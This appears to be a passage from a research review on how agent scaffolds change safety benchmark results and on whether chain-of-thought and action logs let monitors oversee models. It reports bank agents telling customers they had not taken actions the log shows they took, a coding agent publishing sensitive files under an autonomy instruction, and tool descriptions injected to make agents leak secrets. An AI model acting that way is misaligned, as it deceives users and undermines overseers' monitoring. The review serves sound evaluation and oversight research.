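Suppose a passage says that an older man and a younger man took a typing test, and the question is who did badly. The options are (A) the older man, (B) the younger man and (C) the passage doesn't say. The right answer is C.

1. The splitting call receives the passage, the question and the options. It writes two sub-questions: "What happened in the typing test?" and "Do older or younger people find typing harder?"
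2. Each worker receives only its own sub-question. The first can't answer without the passage. The second replies that older people type more slowly on average.
3. The final call receives the original question with its options, along with the workers' answers. The only substantive answer points to A, so the model picks A.

The second worker gave a reasonable answer to the question it received. The mistake came from turning a question about a passage into one about people in general, with no option to say the evidence was missing.

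The example is invented, but Gringras's logs show the same loss of information. In a sample of map-reduce runs, lettered options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting call and 75 of 150 inputs to the final call, but in only 8 of 423 worker inputs. (The sample also included questions without options.)

Gringras tested whether this loss mattered by adding the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. The table shows the number of safe or correct answers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

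| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or 60%, but none of Llama's. The added instruction may have contributed to the recovery. Some of the remaining loss may come from the passage, which was still missing. In a small comparison on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lost only 4, and its workers also saw the original question. The 7.3-point loss is therefore specific to one way of splitting tasks.

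### A different measurement or different behaviour

Question format can change a safety score even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
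| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did best in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences of roughly 5 to 20 points combine the effects of format and scoring. They don't show that removing the answer options makes a model more honest.

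The format effect can't simply explain the map-reduce loss either, because it goes in the opposite direction. Removing the options raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA when the model saw the rest of the question, while map-reduce lowered them. In another version, three calls each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. The multiple-choice total stayed at 772 out of 1,100, and the open-ended total fell only from 843 to 837. Extra calls therefore do little harm if each one receives the whole question.

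A score can fall because the system gives worse answers or because the scoring handles its answers differently. With map-reduce, Opus's score on the multiple-choice tests falls by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but by 10.7 if they are left out. On some borderline requests, DeepSeek's score fell by 14.2 points when the scorer searched for refusal phrases, but rose by 3.6 points when the language-model judge scored the answers.

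Most of the map-reduce loss is harder to classify. A person who sent the typing question through that scaffold would get a biased answer, so the system has become less safe for such questions. But the model has not necessarily become more prejudiced, because the call where the error began did not include the whole question.

Other changes look more like real differences in behaviour. XSTest and OR-Bench have no answer options for map-reduce to drop, yet it cut GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1% and Llama 4's refusals of dangerous requests from 94.4% to 83.2%. In the multi-agent set-up, accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Gains on other tests offset most of this loss in the overall average.

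The critic's instructions probably caused that drop. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied only the wording. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. The strongest warnings about bias lowered it by 22.0 points for Mistral and 2.3 for Opus. The models more often answered "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer.

The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents with access to the outside world, because this version had only three local tools and used a tool in about a quarter of its runs. Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested, but the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points when its results are excluded. In all four set-ups, the models only answered questions, so none could do damage with a tool.

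### Breaking a bank's rules

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested actions instead of answers. Agents in a simulated bank could refund fees, block cards and make transfers under a forty-section manual, much of it based on EU law. Software checked the log of executed actions and the messages sent. A case counted as correct if the agent broke no rule and did everything required.

One harness, the pipeline, looks up the relevant records in advance and has the model choose the actions. Another is a ReAct-style loop with the whole manual in the prompt. The other three are versions of that loop with one change each. In the first, the manual is available only through search. In the second, the prompt includes a long, harmless customer history. In the third, the same model reviews every action and message before it takes effect. Each percentage below is based on 156 cases.

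| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Manual by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

For Qwen, the gap between 82.1% and 93.6% is 18 cases and moves the model from last place to first. Its differences between harnesses are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shows no detectable difference. The evidence that harness effects vary from model to model is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

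Every harness used the same rules and scoring, so these differences are mostly changes in behaviour. Missing information seems to have contributed too. When agents could read the manual only through a search tool, they broke a rule in 17.1% of cases where the search had found no relevant section and in 10.3% of cases where it had found one.

The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents miss required actions more often. It did not help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, where accuracy stayed at 66.7%, presumably because the reviewer miscounted the days just as the agent had. A few lines of date arithmetic in the harness would be a better check than another model call.

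In 26% of the 287 violations, two language-model judges agreed that the agent's message denied the action it had just taken. Typically, the agent processed a late withdrawal and then told the customer that withdrawal was impossible because the deadline had passed. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The customer's scripted second message pleaded for an exception, which may have encouraged such denials, so the exact share is uncertain.

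The bank and its manual are invented, and the models were mid-sized and ran with reasoning switched off. Agents followed 7 of the 11 groups of rules almost perfectly in every harness except the one with search, so the differences come from a small part of the manual.

### Traps for coding agents

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, tested stronger models on 212 programming tasks that contain a trap. In one, a tool's description tells the agent to send secret settings along with an ordinary query. Each task has a harmless twin that involves similar work. A task counts towards the safety score only if the agent completes its twin in all four attempts, so agents don't look safe just because they can't do the work. The harm rate is

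*harm rate = tasks with harm in at least one of four runs / tasks whose twin succeeded four times*

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | not tested | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not tested | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
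| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness matters more for the safety of stronger models. With these models, the same task more often led to harm in one harness but not in another. Weak models caused harm in almost every case, so the harness could make little difference. This is partly because the developers adjusted the benchmark's tasks to try to make Qwen3.5-4B fall into the traps.

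The overall rates don't show the same pattern. Across the three harnesses that ran every model, the gap between a model's highest and lowest harm rate was 8.3 and 11.4 points for the two weaker models, while the median gap for the nine stronger ones was 5.0 points. For most strong models, the harness may therefore affect which traps they fall into more than how many, though GLM-5.3 is a striking exception.

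The wording of the harness's instructions may be one cause. Codex instructs the model to keep going until the task is finished. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 was asked to make internal support files downloadable without a login. It noted in its reasoning that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing, then cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the files. In another Codex run, Kimi K3 decided that the instruction didn't override safety judgement, and stopped. These runs illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it operates.

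Feng and colleagues switched off permission checks in Claude Code and both approvals and the built-in sandbox in Codex, so the results don't describe those products with their protections on. Reasoning and temperature settings also differed between harnesses. When the researchers enabled reasoning for Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent, harm fell from 27% to 23% of runs, but the temperature also changed. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from these settings.

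### What a test of the bare model supports

A bare-model test supports a claim about one version of a model under one question format and one scoring rule. It can also give a first estimate of the average result in a scaffold that passes the whole question to the model. ReAct and the multi-agent critic stayed within 2 points of direct calls on average, and in ShellBench the harness explained only 4.7% of the variation in safety failures. But a single model can change more than the average, which matters to a company deploying that model. GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lost 3.9 points in the multi-agent set-up.

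The test doesn't support claims about scaffolds that withhold information or add their own instructions, and it can't show whether an agent will make a forbidden transfer. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that one research agent raised compliance with harmful requests by 70 percentage points, to 72%, while others left it unchanged or lowered it. Llama 4 resisted users' opinions far more often in map-reduce than in direct calls, so a bad score in direct calls doesn't establish that a model will behave badly in a scaffold either.

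These results don't show how scaffolds affect scheming or assistance with weapons, because Gringras deliberately tested only milder properties. Combining several benchmarks into one safety score isn't a dependable solution, because Gringras estimates the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The score could be nearly useless or quite good.

Developers who want to know whether a scaffolded system is safe have to test that system. They can run the same cases with and without the scaffold, log what each call receives and score the agent's actions. Small tests are likely to miss real differences. Gringras calculates that 500 independent cases in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to about 84%. With 100 cases in each, the fall would have to be more than twice as large to have the same chance of being detected.

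## Do scaffolds make reasoning easier to inspect?

The scaffold passed everything between calls as text and kept a log, so Gringras could trace many of the map-reduce errors to missing information. According to an argument from 2023, a system that gets its abilities from a scaffold is safer than one that gets them from training, because people can read the scaffolded system's goals and plans.

### The argument and its premises

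Suppose two agents handle a company's purchases. Developers trained the first on the savings it achieved, so whatever it aims for is somewhere in its weights. The second is a program that gives a language model a written goal, asks for a plan and passes each step to a separate call. The company can read and edit both the goal and the plan. If the plan involves misleading a supplier, someone should be able to see that before the program carries it out. AISafety.info makes a similar point, that people can't yet interpret most of what happens inside a language model, while a scaffold usually works in ordinary text or code.

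*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, develops the idea into a research programme. Conjecture proposed combining simpler systems that reason in human-like ways, so that a chess program would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." It called computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic." Designers would use as little Magic as possible and record where they used it, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers label code that its memory checks don't cover. They would also keep the system's abilities within a roughly human range, where people have experience of managing risks. One commenter objected that people are not very good at making even companies behave safely.

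Conjecture conceded that this would be a slower route to general AI and withheld most technical details, so the proposal contains no results to evaluate. A shorter summary from Conjecture recommends building systems by component and using language models sparingly.

The argument for safety through scaffolding depends on four premises:

- The system's steps pass through readable text.
- The text carries the information that matters.
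- Each model call is too weak to do much unseen.
- People or programs can check the text at scale.

MAKER, the million-move scaffold, satisfies all four premises fairly well, but its designers already knew the whole plan. The premises are harder to satisfy when the model has to work out what to do.

### One question, answered in pieces

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a small version of the idea in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They gave a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

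With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in one piece of text and then answers. In the researchers' "factored decomposition", one call writes sub-questions, such as when each band formed. Separate calls, which don't see the original question, answer 1996 and 2004. A final call receives the original question with these answers and chooses "yes". If one sub-question depends on the answer to another, the model fills in that answer before the next round. In an intermediate method, the model writes the sub-questions and their answers in a single context.

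Nobody can directly observe whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, so the researchers altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

The truncation test cuts the reasoning off after each step and makes the model answer from what is left. Let *g(u)* be the percentage of answers that already match the final one when the model sees a fraction *u* of the reasoning. The score is the area above this curve:

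*T = ∫₀¹ (100 − g(u)) du*

If agreement rises in a straight line from 80% with no reasoning to 100% with all of it, *T* is 10. If it starts at 60%, *T* is 20. A higher score means the answer depended more on the text.

In the corruption test, another call to the model inserts a mistake into a randomly chosen step. The model then rewrites everything after that step and answers again. The score is the percentage of answers that change.

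A third kind of test adds something that might bias the answer, such as the user suggesting a wrong option. The researchers never saw the model mention these influences in its reasoning, so a drop in accuracy shows that something missing from the stated reasoning affected the answer.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Separately answered sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
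| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when every worked example has the answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Separate calls did best on every faithfulness test, though the researchers attribute the 2.1-point gain in the last row to noise. But they were 4.2 points less accurate than a chain of thought, which erased about two-thirds of the gain from reasoning. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples and answered immediately. A chain of thought added 6.3 points to that, and separate calls added only 2.1. On elementary science questions, separate calls scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for answering immediately. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, a problem that also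 affected Gringras's map-reduce workers.

Isolation also explains much of the gain in the suggestion test, because the calls that answered the sub-questions didn't see the user's suggestion. The scaffold therefore blocked part of the suggestion's influence but did not make the model report the rest. This helps the person who receives the answer more than it helps someone reading the log to find out why the answer is wrong.

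The corruption scores are similarly ambiguous. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model may notice and correct the inserted mistake while rewriting the later steps, which is a good reason for the answer to stay the same. The model is less likely to notice the mistake in a call that contains only one sub-question, so some of the higher sensitivity may be fragility. The test results also conflict in the middle column, where writing sub-questions in one context made the model respond to mistakes three times as often but follow the user's suggestion more.

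*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether a model's dependence on its reasoning is a sound measure of faithfulness. A model that has memorized when both bands formed will give the same answer after someone deletes its reasoning, even if it was an accurate account. The 2023 experiment is good evidence that separating the calls made answers depend more on the text, but weaker evidence that the text accurately described the model's reasons. It also covers only one model, which is now long out of date.

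### Where a model has to write things down

The way transformers work gives the first premise some support. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, points out that information flows only from earlier layers to later ones within a single pass through the network. A result computed in a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. If a network has 100 layers and completes at most one step per layer, a calculation with 1,000 dependent steps needs at least ten passes, with written tokens in between.

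Korbak and colleagues distinguish a necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. A model may write out reasoning it doesn't need because it learned to do so in training, and then the text can look harmless while the decisive computation happens in the activations. Monitoring still catches some misbehaviour in such cases, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

A scaffold can be designed to impose the necessity. If every call starts with a fresh context, only what the software copies across passes from one call to the next. This makes the first premise true between calls, but not within each call.

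It also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Models mostly use words in their ordinary sense because they learned from human writing. Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning on results alone could weaken this tendency, because it rewards a correct answer whether or not the reasoning is readable. Training the reasoning itself to look good could make it less faithful. Automated harness search raises the same concern, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest may not preserve readable messages between calls unless its designers require them.

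### Hints that models use without mentioning them

The second premise, that the text carries the information that matters, can be tested more directly. Anthropic's 2025 safety reports for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 described an experiment in which a model received a question too hard for it and a clue that gave away the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated option A. If the model then answered correctly, it had presumably used the clue, but in some cases its reasoning did not mention doing so.

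METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* repeats the experiment and changes the clues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, within the margin of error. But it noticed that a model could understand all three copied clues without writing anything down, so there was little need for its reasoning to mention them.

METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One hid the answer in an arithmetic expression inside a record of software changes, and another in an email exchange about a riddle. METR measured the probability the model gave each clue's answer when it had to respond immediately. It classed a clue as trivial if that probability was 99% or more, and as requiring written reasoning if it was 1% or less. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers,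 which made a lucky guess very unlikely.

When the clue required written reasoning, the models almost always wrote out their steps. METR examined 21,272 such runs from Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may be labelling errors.

The result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue reads "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Under METR's lenient standard, this is faithful because the calculation is visible, even though the model gives a false source for it. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues.

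METR then gave the question, reasoning and answer to another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge whether the solver had used a clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that had used one and 3.8% of those that had not. It still detected 99% of clue use when the clue was trivial and the reasoning often failed to mention it, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious without a proper derivation. The missing derivation would be less useful as a sign when a hidden influence only affects which of two reasonable answers the model gives, as a user's political opinion might.

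METR also used a prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, because without it Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that the prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

Two papers disagree about what such tests mean. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, and disputes that use. In papers on autonomous systems, the share was 17 of 27. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful, because a network's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. Both can be right, because a doctor who needs to know why a model recommended a treatment needs an accurate explanation, while a monitor looking for sabotage only needs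 enough evidence to notice it.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured legibility and coverage, two simpler properties, instead of trying to measure faithfulness directly. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. A language model graded both from 0 to 4, only on hard problems that the tested model had solved. Converted to percentages, the five models' scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage.

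These scores show that reasoning in 2025 was usually complete and readable, but not that the model used it. A flawless proof written after the model had settled on an answer would also get full marks for coverage. The truncation test checks whether the answer depends on the reasoning but not whether the reasoning is complete, so the two methods complement each other. Emmons and colleagues infer from the difficulty of the problems that the model needed the text, so their conclusion may not hold for a model that can solve the same problems without it.

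### Astra writes less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this statement. A monitor, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol, tries to infer something about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer, which steps it took in a proof or whether it cheated on a programming task. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score combines the share of positive cases it catches with the share of negative cases it clears:

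*g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate*

A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The main cause is that Astra writes shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. The gap nearly closed in several tests when both models wrote at length, but it remained in two, including one about patients' opinions on health questions. In that test, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that information.

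This undermines the third premise, that each call is too weak to do much unseen. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without written reasoning, expressing difficulty as time. The result rose more than eightfold in one generation, from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more kinds of task without reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room for working in the output.

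In 2023, a scaffold's designer could assume that one call did only a little thinking and that anything difficult would need many calls. A single call can now contain a long private chain of thought and a good deal of computation that never becomes text. A designer can still limit the thinking in each call by using a small model or giving each call a very narrow task, as Conjecture recommended. But the best models also do the most unseen thinking, so limiting it probably sacrifices more capability now than it did in 2023.

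Astra's scores also limit the reply that a model's written reasoning is informative when the model needs it to do the task. METR's findings support this reply, but only for tasks a model can't do in its activations. Korbak and colleagues had predicted that there would be fewer such tasks as models improved. Some clues in METR's test that forced the 2025 models to write out their steps might have been trivial for Astra.

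### What the log records anyway

A scaffold can record what a model did even when the model misreports it in its reasoning, because the software runs every tool call and can store the command, the arguments and the result. In Huyut's simulated bank, agents denied actions that the action log showed they had just taken.

OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious from the actions alone. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement is real: on the questions about patients' opinions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's, although its reasoning revealed less. Some of the improvement came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, so Astra's openness has increased less than the overall gain suggests.

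An action log is a better guide to what an agent did than to what it intended. If an agent doing safety research gets a weak result, the log may look the same whether the agent failed or didn't try. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions. Even monitors with access to everything generally did worse for Astra than for Sol. The action log is therefore strong evidence about whether a model secretly deleted a database, but weak evidence about whether it quietly gave bad advice.

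### Too much to read

The fourth premise is that people or programs can check the text at scale, but a complete log can easily be too long for a person to read. One 40-call run of QED-Nano, the proof-writing model, produced about 1.4 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it would take about 70 hours. Dividing a task into more calls makes each step easier to check but increases the total amount of text to check.

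Ordinary code can check parts of the record, such as whether a transfer exceeded a limit or a file was deleted without approval. Nobody has to read the rest for those checks. Judging whether a plan is deceptive takes another model. OpenAI now runs models as monitors on all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Long records can also be hard for monitors to follow. In a test of whether a model had obtained consent, the monitor had trouble telling from Sol's long reasoning whether approval had come before the code ran.

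False alarms add to the work, as they do for classifiers. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, a monitor as accurate as METR's detector would flag about 38 good runs for every bad one it caught. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms can be acceptable when the response takes little effort, such as having the model try again. They are much harder to manage if every alarm goes to a person.

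Checking reasoning at scale is possible, but it usually means trusting a second model to read what the first one wrote. A log is still better than no record, because investigators can return to it after something goes wrong. Activation monitors may help where the text leaves something out, and OpenAI lists them among the alternatives it is investigating.

### Readable to whom

The 2023 argument depended on the operator being able to read what passed through the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did far better when the harness kept the model's private reasoning than when the model had to rely on visible notes. ARC Prize could not read that reasoning, so with the better-performing harness, the operator could not see the most informative part of the record.

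Developers have a legitimate reason to hide a model's reasoning from users. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing it could put pressure on a company to train the reasoning to look safe, which might make it less informative. They don't recommend either showing or hiding it. If they are right about the pressure, a developer may have to hide the reasoning from everyone else to keep it informative for its own use.

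Giving independent testers special access partly solves this problem. Before Astra's release, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had two days of access to a version with visible reasoning. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 when it compared how often the models' reasoning showed awareness of being tested. A customer whose agent has made an expensive mistake doesn't get this access, and may have only the tool calls and the model's own explanation.

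Changes in architecture could also leave developers unable to read a model's reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers the reaction to OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing a token. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning, because "others might" go further even if OpenAI does not.
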